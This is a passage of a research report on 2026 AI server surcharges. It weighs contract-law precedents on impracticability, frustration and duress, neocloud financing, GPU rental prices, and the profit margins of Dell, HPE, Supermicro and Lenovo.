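| Maple Farms v City School District (1974) | Milk up 23% in six months | No |
| Schafer v Sunset Packing (1970) | Costs double the contract price | No |
| Mineral Park v Howard (1916) | Gravel 10 to 12 times the usual cost | Yes |

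In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974), a dairy asked the New York Supreme Court to release it from a contract to supply milk to schools. The judge quoted an earlier case, in which a contractor could have reached the remaining gravel only at enormous expense, and distinguished that situation from ordinary economic hardship.

The relevant cost is that of the whole server, because the server is what the maker promised to deliver. Dell's demand on XTX was 11–13% of the price, and the highest surcharge in the November reports was 45%. Memory prices alone have risen about sixfold since mid-2025, which may sound closer to the gravel case than to the milk case, but memory is only part of the server. A CPU node that has tripled in cost would be a more serious case, particularly if the maker signed before memory prices began to rise.

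### Westinghouse and the missing uranium

To help sell its nuclear reactors, Westinghouse promised many of the buyers uranium at prices that didn't follow the market. When it announced in September 1975 that it wouldn't honor the contracts, it had promised about 81 million pounds but had only about 15 million.

The price of uranium had risen from $6 to about $41 a pound in roughly three years, according to the chairman of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (1976). *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems* gives an average contract price of $9.50 a pound and a market price of $40, a difference of about $2 billion on the 65 million pounds in dispute. The contracts involved 27 utilities, many of which sued.

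Westinghouse argued that the oil crisis and the actions of foreign uranium producers had made delivery impracticable. In 1978 Judge Robert Merhige ruled that it had failed to prove this, but he postponed a final decision on what it owed. *An Empirical Case Study of Informal Alternative Dispute Resolution* (Bacigal, 1988) describes how Merhige used this "qualified ruling" to push both sides towards a settlement. He gave parties at his home for the negotiators and made the lawyers work weekends. The Richmond Times-Dispatch reported that by January 1980 Westinghouse had settled, or nearly settled, 15 of 17 lawsuits, which covered over 85% of the uranium.

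The settlement with Virginia Electric and Power shows roughly what a strong claim was worth. The utility valued the cash, uranium and services it received at more than $380 million, or about $27 for each of the roughly 14 million pounds in dispute. That was nearly 90% of the $30.50-a-pound difference between the market price and the average contract price. Westinghouse said the settlement cost it $202 million, a little under half the difference.

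Westinghouse's mistake resembles that of a server maker that accepts fixed-price orders before buying the memory. Its losses were far larger in proportion, because uranium was the whole product and cost over four times the contract price. The utilities could also wait, since uranium doesn't become obsolete, and they accepted deliveries of some of it until 1994. AI servers delivered four years late would be worth very little, so a server buyer has more reason than a utility to pay the higher price and dispute it afterwards.

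Westinghouse did better in a separate dispute over spent nuclear fuel, which it had promised to remove from a Florida power plant. Both sides had expected someone to reprocess the fuel, but the government then banned commercial reprocessing. In *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1987), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit accepted the defense of impracticability, which a lower court had rejected. Server makers are in a different position because they can still buy memory, though at higher prices.

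### Alcoa against Essex, where the judge changed the price

In 1967 the aluminum producer Alcoa agreed to turn a raw material, alumina, into aluminum for the wire maker Essex for at least 16 years. The price was partly tied to an index of industrial prices, which both companies expected to track Alcoa's costs. After 1973 the price of electricity, which smelting uses in huge quantities, rose much faster than the index. Alcoa stood to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the contract.

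In 1980 a federal judge in Pennsylvania changed the price in Alcoa's contract with Essex so that Essex would pay enough to give Alcoa a profit of one cent a pound, up to a ceiling in the original contract. The judge relied on impracticability and on mutual mistake, since both companies had wrongly believed that the contract's price index would keep Alcoa's profit within a reasonable range. The companies settled before an appeals court could rule.

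The Alcoa decision is hard to reconcile with the Eastern decision, where a price index had also stopped tracking the seller's costs. Part of the difference is that Alcoa had proved its loss and Gulf hadn't. The judges also disagreed about how much risk a seller accepts when it agrees to an index. US courts have rarely followed the Alcoa decision, and many lawyers regard it as an outlier.

The comparison would help a server maker most if its contract tied the price to a memory index that both sides had chosen to protect the maker's margin, and that index had then failed. A plain fixed-price contract has no formula to repair. XTX claims that it agreed to pay $5 million to avoid increases. If the court accepts this, the comparison would be weaker still, because the agreement suggests that the two companies had considered the risk and assigned it to Dell.

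### Frustration in England and Ireland

English and Irish law have no general rule of impracticability, so a seller would have to argue frustration, which ends a contract when later events make performance radically different from what the parties agreed. The courts apply this strictly. In a case about the closure of the Suez Canal that the Florida judge quoted, Lord Denning said that for a contract to be frustrated, it must be "positively unjust" to hold the parties to it.

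The usual starting point is the House of Lords' decision in *Davis Contractors v Fareham Urban DC* (1956). A builder had agreed to put up 78 houses for £92,425. Skilled workers were scarce after the war, and the job took 22 months instead of eight. The council paid £94,424, including adjustments that the contract allowed, but the builder argued that the delay had ended the contract and entitled it to a reasonable price for the work. The House of Lords rejected this argument because the work, though slower and more expensive, was still what the builder had agreed to do.

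The builder had sent a letter with its bid, making the offer depend on an adequate supply of labor and materials. The judges held that this letter wasn't part of the final contract. A server maker that mentions possible shortages in a quote could have the same problem if the signed agreement doesn't mention them.

The Irish Supreme Court applied the same test in the 1990s in Neville v Guardian Builders, a dispute about access to a building site, and decided that greater difficulty hadn't frustrated the contract. Frustration ends a contract, so it would also be an awkward argument for a seller that wants to keep the sale.

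Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which suspends or ends a seller's duties after certain events. These clauses can excuse sellers more readily than the general law does, but judges still distinguish between a high price and a shortage. *Tennants (Lancashire) Ltd v. C. S. Wilson & Co., Ltd* (House of Lords, 1917) concerned a chemical that became scarce when the First World War began. The contract let the seller suspend deliveries if certain events hindered them. Most of the judges held that the higher price didn't count as a hindrance but the shortage did, because the seller could have supplied this buyer only by leaving its other customers with none.

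In *Thames Valley Power Ltd v Total Gas Power Ltd* (2006), a gas supplier argued that a "sufficiently dramatic" rise in the market price could itself be force majeure, but the judge rejected the argument. Lenovo's terms seem designed to avoid such a result, because they exclude liability for delays due to a material increase in supply costs.

### Buyers who paid and then wanted their money back

If a buyer agrees to the higher price, the seller can argue that the two sides have changed their contract. The buyer's main answer is economic duress, which means that it agreed only because an illegitimate threat left it no practical alternative. A threat to break a contract can count as illegitimate.

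In April 1972 the South Korean shipbuilder Hyundai agreed to build a tanker, the Atlantic Baron, for North Ocean Shipping. The price was $30.95 million in five installments. After the United States devalued the dollar by 10% in early 1973, Hyundai demanded 10% more on the four remaining installments. North Ocean replied that it owed nothing extra and suggested arbitration, but it had a very profitable charter lined up with Shell and needed the ship. In June it agreed to pay "without prejudice" to its rights.

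North Ocean took delivery in November 1974 and didn't ask for the extra money back until July 1975. In 1978 an English judge found that Hyundai had used economic duress, so North Ocean could have cancelled its agreement to pay more. But North Ocean lost because the judge held that it had accepted the new price by making the final payments without protest and then waiting eight months.

The surcharge in that case was close to the one Dell demanded from XTX, and both buyers had a use waiting for the goods. A tanker half built to order is harder to replace than a server, though during a shortage the difference may be small. The case should worry the trading firms that paid surcharges in 2026 and took delivery without objecting. Wanting to stay on good terms with a supplier is a sensible commercial reason not to object, but North Ocean had a similar reason, since Hyundai was building it a second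 ship.

The buyer won in Austin Instrument v Loral, which New York's highest court decided in 1971 by four votes to three. Loral had a $6 million contract to make radar sets for the US Navy and bought gears for them from Austin. In 1966 Austin stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices and a second order. Loral tried ten other gear makers, but none could deliver in time. It gave in and wrote to Austin that it had no choice. About a year later, after the last delivery, it claimed back the price increase.

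The increase was only $22,250. Loral paid because late delivery could have led to penalties on a contract about 270 times as large, or to the loss of that contract. The court required proof that Loral couldn't get the gears elsewhere and that suing Austin for damages wouldn't have been an adequate remedy. It also excused Loral's delay in challenging the increase, because Loral had reason to fear that Austin would stop deliveries again.

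An AI server buyer would need similar evidence. Written refusals or long delivery dates from other makers would help, and so would Dell's reported remark that customers who left had come back. The seller could answer that the buyer could have rented GPUs from CoreWeave or another cloud company. A trading firm usually has no customer like the Navy that would penalize it for being late. Its loss is the research it can't do, which is hard to put a figure on, and this supports the argument that damages wouldn't have been adequate.

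In the US, section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code also lets the two sides change a price without the buyer getting anything new in return, provided they act in good faith. Under the official comment, a market shift that turns the sale into a loss may be a legitimate reason for the change, even if it wouldn't excuse the seller under section 2-615. A server maker facing a real loss could therefore ask for more and enforce the increase if the buyer freely agreed, but it would risk losing the increase if it threatened the buyer. In Roth Steel v Sharon Steel (1983), an appeals court accepted that a steel maker had a commercial reason to raise its prices in 1973, but refused to enforce the increase because the company had threatened to stop deliveries.

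### Protest and escrow

A buyer who protests tells the seller that it hasn't accepted the new price. In the United States, section 1-308 of the code lets a buyer pay "under protest" without giving up rights it expressly reserves. English and Irish courts treat a protest as evidence, but a buyer can undo its effect by later staying silent, as North Ocean did.

Protesting a price increase doesn't by itself entitle the buyer to a refund. If the contract allowed the increase, the buyer owed the money. If the buyer signed an amendment with the new price, it still has to show duress or another reason the amendment isn't binding.

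Suppose a buyer owes $10 million for servers and the maker demands another $3 million. If the buyer pays the full $13 million without objecting, the maker can argue that the buyer agreed to the increase, and this argument gets stronger with each month of silence. If the buyer pays under protest and sues soon after delivery, that argument is much weaker, but the maker has the $3 million and the buyer has to win it back. If the buyer pays $10 million and puts the other $3 million into escrow, neither side has given up its claim to the escrowed money. A court can then use the contract to decide who gets it, and the buyer may never have to prove duress.

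Escrow also protects the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt, a small risk with Dell but a larger one with a reseller. Much depends on the escrow agreement, which should state exactly when the money will be released and that the deposit isn't an acceptance of the new price. XTX's agreement isn't public. XTX sued in June, while it was still arranging delivery, so it at least avoided the kind of delay that made North Ocean lose its case.

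### Which decisions count in Dublin

XTX's case is before Ireland's High Court, which has to follow decisions of the Irish Supreme Court and Court of Appeal. It isn't bound by English decisions made after Irish independence, but Irish judges often follow them in contract law.

| Decision | Court | Weight in the Irish High Court, if Irish law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Neville v Guardian Builders | Irish Supreme Court | Binding on the test for frustration |
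| Davis v Fareham | House of Lords, 1956 | Persuasive, and the Irish Supreme Court has used its test |
| Tennants v Wilson | House of Lords, 1917 | Older authority from before independence, about one clause |
| The Atlantic Baron, Sky Petroleum, Thames Valley | English High Court | Persuasive |
| Eastern, Westinghouse, Alcoa, Austin, Roth | US courts | Illustrations only |

Irish courts have decided fewer cases on economic duress than on frustration, so the English decisions would probably matter more on duress. If XTX's contract specified the law of a US state, the American cases would matter much more, and the Irish judge would normally hear expert witnesses on that state's law.

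## Cloud companies: advance notice for the largest, financing gaps for the smaller

The trading firms that paid surcharges had enough cash to do so. Hyperscalers have far more cash, and some also learned in August 2026, months in advance, that AI servers would cost more. Neoclouds are more exposed because they buy servers mostly with borrowed money, which they expect to repay from rents already agreed with customers.

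### The August notice on Nvidia systems

Many servers with Nvidia's AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027, Ford and King (2026) reported in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, a Bloomberg article of August 22. The increase affects systems built around Nvidia's current Grace Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Buyers heard about it from companies that build servers to order for data center operators such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

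Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the process. Nvidia didn't respond, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia customers notified about AI related price hikes above 15pc*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Prices to Rise 17%, Starcloud CEO on Orbital Data Centers* (2026), published two days later, gives a single figure of 17%.

The size of the increase depends on the chip generation and the amount of memory. By Mujtaba's figures, memory makes up 26% of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack and 9% for Grace Blackwell. For memory alone to add 15% to the cost of a rack, its price would have to rise by 58% for Vera Rubin and by 167% for Grace Blackwell. An increase of over 15% on the older Grace Blackwell may therefore include other costs, unless the 9% figure predates much of the rise in memory prices.

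The increase applies based on shipping date, and Ford and King don't say whether it covers orders already placed. It probably covers some, because certain server components take 40 weeks or more to arrive, so buyers must have ordered many of the systems due in January before they heard about the increase in August. This amounts to repricing only if those orders had a fixed price, and the contracts aren't public.

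Even so, with more than four months' notice, a hyperscaler can change its budget, choose a configuration with less memory or try to get systems shipped before the end of the year. The trading firms reportedly faced their surcharges at delivery, when it was too late for any of these steps.

### Whether hyperscalers' contracts cap the increases

SEC-API.io, which sells access to company filings, reviewed the disclosures of 42 companies in *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026). The review states that hyperscalers "hold contracts that cap their increases", but it doesn't specify which prices the contracts cap or cite a filing for the claim. Its entries for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle don't mention a price ceiling.

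Amazon's disclosures suggest that any protection is incomplete. In July the company raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from about $200 billion to about $220 billion, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the higher cost of memory. A ceiling may have kept the increase from being larger.

The claim is most believable for the memory that hyperscalers buy themselves, since TrendForce has described price ceilings in some of their memory contracts. Those ceilings don't cover the HBM inside Nvidia's GPUs, so a hyperscaler with such a contract could still pay 15% more for a Vera Rubin rack.

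Cash probably protects these companies better than any publicly known contract term, but it protects some less than others. Oracle's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion in its last fiscal year, according to SEC-API.io, so more expensive servers mean more borrowing.

Hyperscalers can also fix their costs by renting. Microsoft has agreed to pay the neocloud IREN $9.7 billion over five years for 200 megawatts of computing, with 20% paid in advance. If the rent is fixed, IREN must cover any price increase on servers it hasn't yet bought.

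### How a neocloud borrows against a rental contract

Before building a large cluster, a neocloud usually signs a contract to rent out the GPUs for four or five years, often to an AI developer. Neoclouds depend on large customers that must pay whether or not they use the machines, according to 中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026), a summary of brokerage research.

The neocloud then takes the contract to a lender. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that a loan that runs as long as the rental contract removes most of the risk that rents will fall before the neocloud has repaid it. The interest rate depends heavily on how likely the customer is to keep paying. Some hyperscalers therefore sign the rental contract themselves and pass the computing capacity on to an AI developer. The lender can then rely on payments from a customer with excellent credit, and the hyperscaler keeps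 part of the revenue.

The lender finances part of the purchase and takes the GPUs as security. The neocloud pays the rest with its own cash or a prepayment from the customer, and orders the servers. Once they are running, the customer's rent covers the operating costs and loan payments.

If the server maker adds a surcharge before delivery, the neocloud must pay more for the servers but collects the same fixed rent. The lender might agree to a larger loan, though the income backing it would be unchanged. Otherwise the neocloud has to find the whole surcharge elsewhere. 刘 describes the same problem of fixed rent and a server price that can change.

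Refusing to pay is risky too, because a neocloud earns no rent without servers. According to an estimate in research summarized by 中财网, a one-quarter delay is enough to push a project's return below its cost of capital.

### A hypothetical: a 25% surcharge on $100 million of servers

Suppose a neocloud orders GPU servers for $100 million and has a five-year contract to rent them out for $36 million a year. Space, electricity and staff cost $6 million a year, which leaves $30 million. The neocloud borrows $80 million at 7% and adds $20 million of its own. It repays the loan in five yearly payments of $19.5 million.

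Before financing, the project returns about 15% a year, in line with the "teens" that SemiAnalysis reports for most such deals. Then the server maker asks for another $25 million. The table compares three ways to pay it, assuming any second loan also runs for five years.

| | Original plan | Surcharge paid in cash | Surcharge borrowed at 7% | Surcharge borrowed at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $100 million | $125 million | $125 million | $125 million |
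| Total borrowed | $80 million | $80 million | $105 million | $105 million |
| Neocloud's own cash | $20 million | $45 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Left each year after costs and loan payments | $10.5 million | $10.5 million | $4.4 million | $3.0 million |
| Time to recover its own cash | 1.9 years | 4.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Gain or loss over five years | +$32.4 million | +$7.4 million | +$2.0 million | –$4.8 million |

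If the neocloud can't borrow more, a 25% surcharge more than doubles the cash it needs. The project's return before financing falls from 15% to about 6%, below the interest rate on the loan. If the neocloud takes a second loan at 15% interest, it still hasn't recovered its own $20 million when the rental contract ends.

The table gives the servers no value after five years, which is probably too pessimistic. CoreWeave has a 2020 chip rented out until 2029, according to SEC-API.io. But nobody knows what today's GPUs will earn in the 2030s, and the loan payments are due before then.

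### CoreWeave and Nscale

The gap between the last two columns matters because CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has faced both interest rates. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts the rate on 96% of CoreWeave's debt at 7%, thanks to customers with top credit ratings. Investors wanted 15–16% on its ordinary bonds, which no particular rental contract backs. A surcharge that doesn't fit into the contract-backed loan could therefore cost about twice as much per dollar to finance as the servers.

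CoreWeave is trying to avoid that kind of borrowing. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects most of the money it needs in 2027 to come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. Its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said new debt would be tied to a set of contracts. CoreWeave lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it can't easily pay surcharges out of profits.

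In August CoreWeave had $104.2 billion of signed business that it hadn't yet billed, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026), but it has to install the servers before it can collect most of that money.

Nscale is at an earlier stage. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* that Nscale is preparing to sell shares to the public and that the AI developer Anthropic committed about $45 billion to it in 2026. In the same article, Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, warns that neoclouds may not deliver on their backlogs if lenders pull back. Given their finances, a surcharge could hurt Nscale or CoreWeave, but neither Gibson nor Wheatley mentions one on an order from either company.

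SEC-API.io estimates that the group as a whole has $45–50 billion available and $165–175 billion of contracted construction, of which 21% is running. If the remaining 79% accounts for the same share of the cost, it will cost about $134 billion, and each 10% increase in that cost would use up more than a quarter of the available money.

Nvidia may cover some of the shortfall because it wants these companies to keep buying its chips. By October it had put over $170 billion at risk in support of neoclouds and their customers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*. Raveni points out that such support makes the companies financially dependent on one another, so a fall in demand could hurt chip makers, neoclouds and lenders at once.

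### Paying Lenovo in advance

Lenovo's finance chief told 刘 that some customers now pay 100% in advance. Lenovo asks certain neoclouds to do so, partly because slow payment ties up money it needs to buy parts.

A neocloud that pays $100 million six months before delivery loses about $3.5 million in interest at an annual rate of 7%, or $7.5 million at 15%. It may also struggle to borrow the money, since lenders want GPUs as security and the neocloud doesn't own any yet.

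In some projects, an outside financier lends the neocloud the money, and the financier, rather than Lenovo, then bears the risk that the neocloud will fail. But Lenovo's published terms let it raise the price even after charging the customer, so a neocloud could pay in full with borrowed money and still get a bill for more.

### What renters paid in 2026

Rents for Nvidia processors rose through most of 2026. SemiAnalysis tracks the price of one-year contracts for the H100, an older GPU. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives figures for the newer B200 from the data firm Silicon Data. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, adds two more series for the three months to early December.

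| Processor and type of rental | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | $1.70 to $2.35 an hour (+38%) | SemiAnalysis |
| B200, spot | May to November 2026 | +28% | 钛媒体 |
| B200, 12-month contract | May to November 2026 | +22% | 钛媒体 |
| B200, 24-month contract | May to November 2026 | +14% | 钛媒体 |
| B200, index from Ornn | Three months to early December | $6.38 to $8.92 an hour (+40%) | Сизов |
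| B200, index from SemiAnalysis | Three months to early December | $5.52 to $6.62 an hour (+20%) | Сизов |

The two B200 indexes differ by more than $2 an hour, so the direction of prices is more reliable than any single figure. Prices rose less for longer contracts than for short ones, which suggests that renters expect some relief later. Customers with existing fixed-price contracts don't pay the new rates until they renew or rent more computing.

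Cloud companies also raised their advertised prices. CoreWeave's rose 25% in July, according to SEC-API.io. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services had raised its GPU prices by 20% by late August, but gives no reason.

AI developers can't necessarily pass these increases on to their customers. They often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026).

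### Server costs or demand

*Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, published by The Information, reports that many cloud providers raised prices because servers had become more expensive and harder to budget for. The Information interviewed cloud executives and companies that sell server racks, and looked at public prices. Cloud executives have an obvious reason to blame their suppliers, but the explanation is plausible. The hypothetical neocloud, for example, would need $37.5 million a year after operating costs, instead of $30 million, to keep its 15% return after a 25% surcharge, so it would have to raise the rent it charges by about 21%.

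By the same calculation, the 20–30% rise in GPU server prices that the Financial Times' source described would justify a rent increase of 17–25%. Amazon's 20% increase and the 22% rise in 12-month B200 contracts fall within that range, but Ornn's 40% is above it. The cost of new servers could therefore explain much of the rent increase on new B200s, but a provider can also charge the higher rent for B200s it bought before prices rose and keep the increase as extra profit.

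The H100 is a better test because most of the H100s for rent in early 2026 were already in data centers, and expensive memory doesn't change what their owners paid for them. The 38% rise must therefore come mainly from a shortage of computing capacity. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage largely to AI agents and to tools that generate images and video. It also found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

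The companies' remarks also point to demand. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune. The head of Nebius, another neocloud, said it could sell all its 2027 capacity at current prices but was choosing not to. If Nebius is waiting for a better price, it is trying to do more than recover its costs.

Server costs can still raise the rent on old machines indirectly. SemiAnalysis found that operators delayed or dropped some new clusters after server makers' repricing in early 2026 made them less profitable. Fewer new GPUs came onto the market, so renters competed harder for the old ones. Higher rents in turn encourage neoclouds to buy more servers, which raises demand for memory and pushes server costs up further.

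In late November, SpaceX, which rents out AI computing, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, according to *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic had returned some chips, and new US limits on renting to Chinese customers were freeing up more. Memory was still getting more expensive, so the cut suggests that a provider with idle chips will lower its rent whatever new servers cost. If the price is per GPU-hour, though, $11 is still above both B200 indexes, and SpaceX may only have been correcting an unusually high price.

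So far there is little sign of a general fall. Сизов reports that Silicon Data's head of research told TechCrunch the firm had seen no evidence of weaker demand, and that Ornn described a small, one-off dip in short-term rentals. In December, however, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* raised the possibility that some developers had committed to more servers than they needed. If many of them start subletting, neoclouds will find it harder to recover higher server costs through new contracts.

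### Delayed and abandoned projects

SemiAnalysis provides the most direct evidence that repricing has stopped projects. It writes that higher server prices forced some operators to "slow-roll or abandon deployments". The firm helps AI developers find GPUs to rent, so it is well placed to hear about such decisions. But it doesn't name the operators or say how many there were, and its account covers only the first months of 2026.

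Delays that companies have disclosed often have other causes. When Supermicro's revenue fell short in its most recently reported quarter, its chief executive, Charles Liang, blamed customers' problems with power, cooling and networking, according to SEC-API.io. Ford and King list labor shortages, tighter lending and local opposition among the existing obstacles to data centers. If a project with several of these problems fails after a surcharge, the surcharge may not be the main reason.

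A project with a fixed budget can also shrink instead of stopping. The European Union has committed around €20 billion to a group of large AI data centers it calls gigafactories, and The Next Web notes that the budgets and bids date from before the increase. If servers cost 15% more, the same budget buys 13% fewer of them.

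## Do the increases only cover costs? The server makers' accounts

The server makers say they are passing on higher parts costs. If a maker raises its price by only the extra cost, its profit on each server stays the same in dollars but shrinks as a percentage of the price. For example, a maker might earn $1,200, or 12%, on a $10,000 server. If the parts become $5,000 more expensive and the price rises by the same amount, the maker still earns $1,200, but that is 8% of the new price. At Dell and HPE, profit percentages rose in 2026.

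Company accounts give two profit margins. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for parts and assembly. Operating margin is the share left after also paying for salaries, research, marketing and other overheads. In the quarter to April 2026, HPE had a gross margin of 36.9% and an operating margin of 13.3% (HPE, 2026). HPE also sells networking equipment and software, so its gross margin is far higher than that of a company that mostly assembles servers.

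### Dell's quarter to October 30

Dell reports its infrastructure business (servers, networking and storage) separately from its PCs. The table shows the infrastructure results that Dell (2026) published in November, with the previous year's figures calculated from the growth rates.

| | Three months to October 30, 2026 | Growth | A year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | $22.0 billion | 291% | $5.6 billion |
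| Traditional servers and networking | $15.0 billion | 235% | $4.5 billion |
| Storage | $4.9 billion | 24% | $4.0 billion |
| All infrastructure revenue | $42.0 billion | 198% | $14.1 billion |
| Operating income | $7.1 billion | 308% | $1.7 billion |
| Operating margin | 16.9% | | 12.3% |

At the old margin, Dell would have earned about $5.2 billion on this revenue, so the wider margin added roughly $1.9 billion in three months. The simplest explanation is that prices rose by more than total costs. The margin could also have widened because of a change in what Dell sold, lower overheads, or parts bought earlier at lower prices.

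The change in product mix probably held down Dell's margin. AI servers grew from 40% of infrastructure revenue to 52%, while storage fell from 28% to 12%. Dell's finance chief, David Kennedy, said profitability had risen "even as AI servers become a larger part of our business", which implies that AI servers have a lower margin than the rest. Dell doesn't publish that margin. If it was 5% in both years, the margin on everything else would have risen from 17% to 30%. If it was 10%, the rise would have been from 14% to about 25%. The extra profit may therefore have come mostly from traditional servers, where memory is a large share of the cost. The mix of traditional servers may also have changed, because the CPU servers for AI inference that 杨 describes may earn more than ordinary ones.

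Lower overheads clearly helped. Kennedy said they had fallen to 7% of revenue across the whole company, the lowest in its 42-year history. Adding that 7% to the combined operating margin of the infrastructure and PC businesses, about 14%, gives a gross margin of around 21%, leaving out some costs such as stock compensation. But overheads fall as a percentage of revenue partly because prices go up, since a salesperson doesn't cost three times as much when the price of a server triples.

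A gross margin of 21% also means that Dell charges about $127 for every $100 it spends on parts and assembly. If memory becomes $100 more expensive and Dell keeps the same margin, the customer pays about $127 more. Dell can truthfully blame memory for the increase and still make about $27 more in gross profit.

### Cheap parts in the warehouse

Dell's inventories rose from $10.4 billion to $29.4 billion in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026). They grew faster than its sales, which doubled. Dell's gross margin was 21%, so what it sold in the quarter cost it about $43 billion. At that rate, the inventory would last about two months.

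Memory contract prices were rising by 13–18% a quarter at the time, so memory bought two months earlier would have cost about 9% less than new memory. That would save about 6% on a CPU node where memory makes up 70% of the cost, and about 1% on a GPU server where ordinary memory makes up 10%. Dell may hold more than two months' supply of memory and less of other parts, which would make the savings larger. They would also have been much larger in early 2026, when prices nearly doubled in a quarter.

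Memory bought earlier at lower prices does little to support the claim that the increases only cover costs. A customer who pays today's price for memory that Dell bought in August pays more than Dell did. Dell could answer that it has to replace the memory at today's price. That is a reasonable argument for a new quote, but a weaker one for a surcharge on an old order if Dell already had the memory for it.

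At 5% interest, holding the additional $19 billion of inventory costs about $240 million a quarter, or around an eighth of the $1.9 billion.

### The squeeze in the spring

Dell's accounts looked much worse earlier in the year. In the quarter to May 1, its gross margin fell by 3.3 percentage points to 17.8%, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand*. In its filing, Dell blamed memory makers' limited capacity, and Jeff Clarke said memory spot prices had risen "nearly 5.5 times" in six months.

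Part of that fall came from selling more AI servers. Revenue from them rose from less than $2 billion to $16.1 billion in a year, and their low margins pull down the average even if Dell absorbs no memory costs. But if the estimate of 21% for October is right, Dell regained all 3.3 points within two quarters, while AI servers became an even larger share of its sales. Dell may have absorbed some of the cost in the spring, when it was still delivering orders it had priced too low, and recovered it once new prices and surcharges took effect. The accounts are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because no server maker reports its repriced orders separately.

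For the same reason, a high average margin is weak evidence of the margin on any one customer's order. Dell could be making a large profit on servers it quoted in September and only avoiding a loss on those it sold in 2025.

### HPE's profits rose while its prices did

HPE's results offer a cleaner test because the company attributed its server growth "predominantly" to higher prices. Its server revenue rose by 32.7% in the quarter to April 2026. HPE (2026) reported in June that revenue in Cloud & AI, the division that includes servers, rose by 22.9% to $7.7 billion, and that the division's operating margin rose from 6.6% to 12.4%. The division therefore had $1.4 billion more revenue and about $540 million more operating profit, so it kept roughly 38 cents of each additional dollar as operating profit.

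The comparison somewhat overstates HPE's improvement, because 6.6% was an unusually weak result. The division had earned 8.4% one quarter earlier, according to HPE's March release (HPE, 2026). Starting from 8.4%, it would still have kept about 30 cents of each additional dollar. Memory bought earlier at lower prices could account for some of this, since contract prices were rising fastest in those months.

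These profits are hard to reconcile with Antonio Neri's description of HPE's surcharge as covering only the added cost of parts, because such a surcharge lowers the percentage margin. The increase in margin must have come from somewhere else, most likely from new quotes, on which HPE can charge as much as customers will pay.

Neri has since linked HPE's growth through resellers to its price increases, saying in *HPE CEO Antonio Neri On 'Amazing' Channel Performance, Accelerating 'Momentum' In 2027* (Burke, 2026) that the first quarter was the low point because HPE hadn't yet factored in "all the pricing actions for the commodities". *HPE Posts Its Fastest Revenue Growth on Record* (Faisal, 2026) reports that server revenue reached $8.8 billion in the quarter to October, 95% more than a year before.

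HPE expects its operating margin, which had been rising, to slip from 15.1% to 14–15% in the fiscal year to October 2027, and its Cloud & AI margin to slip to about 14%, according to CFi.CN's *AI订单翻倍HPE业绩大超预期 股价却因毛利率压力跌16%* (2026). The finance chief blamed a larger share of AI servers and the cost of memory and flash. The shares fell 16% on the warning. But HPE still forecasts that operating profit will grow by 23–30%, which suggests that it isn't absorbing the higher costs on its customers' behalf.

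### Supermicro and Lenovo

Supermicro depends more on AI servers than Dell or HPE do. According to Deloitte, GPU systems made up 80% of its revenue in early 2026. Its gross margin has varied a lot from quarter to quarter. The table's figures for the first two quarters come from Supermicro (2026), those for the third from the company's next release, and those for the last two from secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026).

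| Quarter to the end of | Sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $5.0 billion | 9.3% |
| December 2025 | $12.7 billion | 6.3% |
| March 2026 | $10.2 billion | 9.9% |
| June 2026 | $11.1 billion | 17.5% |
| September 2026 | $19.9 billion | 12.7% |

From the December quarter to the September quarter, sales rose by 57% and gross profit more than tripled, from $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion. Prices appear to have risen faster than costs, although the December quarter was a low starting point. The company had forecast a gross margin of only 10.4–10.8% for the September quarter, so either its costs were lower than expected or its prices were higher.

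About $2.3 billion of the September revenue came from deployments planned for earlier periods, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*. Cost increases after signing are likely to be largest on delayed orders. It is unknown how much of that revenue, if any, came from surcharges.

Lenovo is the hardest to judge because Deloitte gives no margin for Lenovo's servers. Deloitte reports that AI products brought in 38% of Lenovo's revenue in the quarter to March 2026, when the company had its fastest growth in five years, but revenue growth alone doesn't show whether Lenovo earned more or less on each machine.

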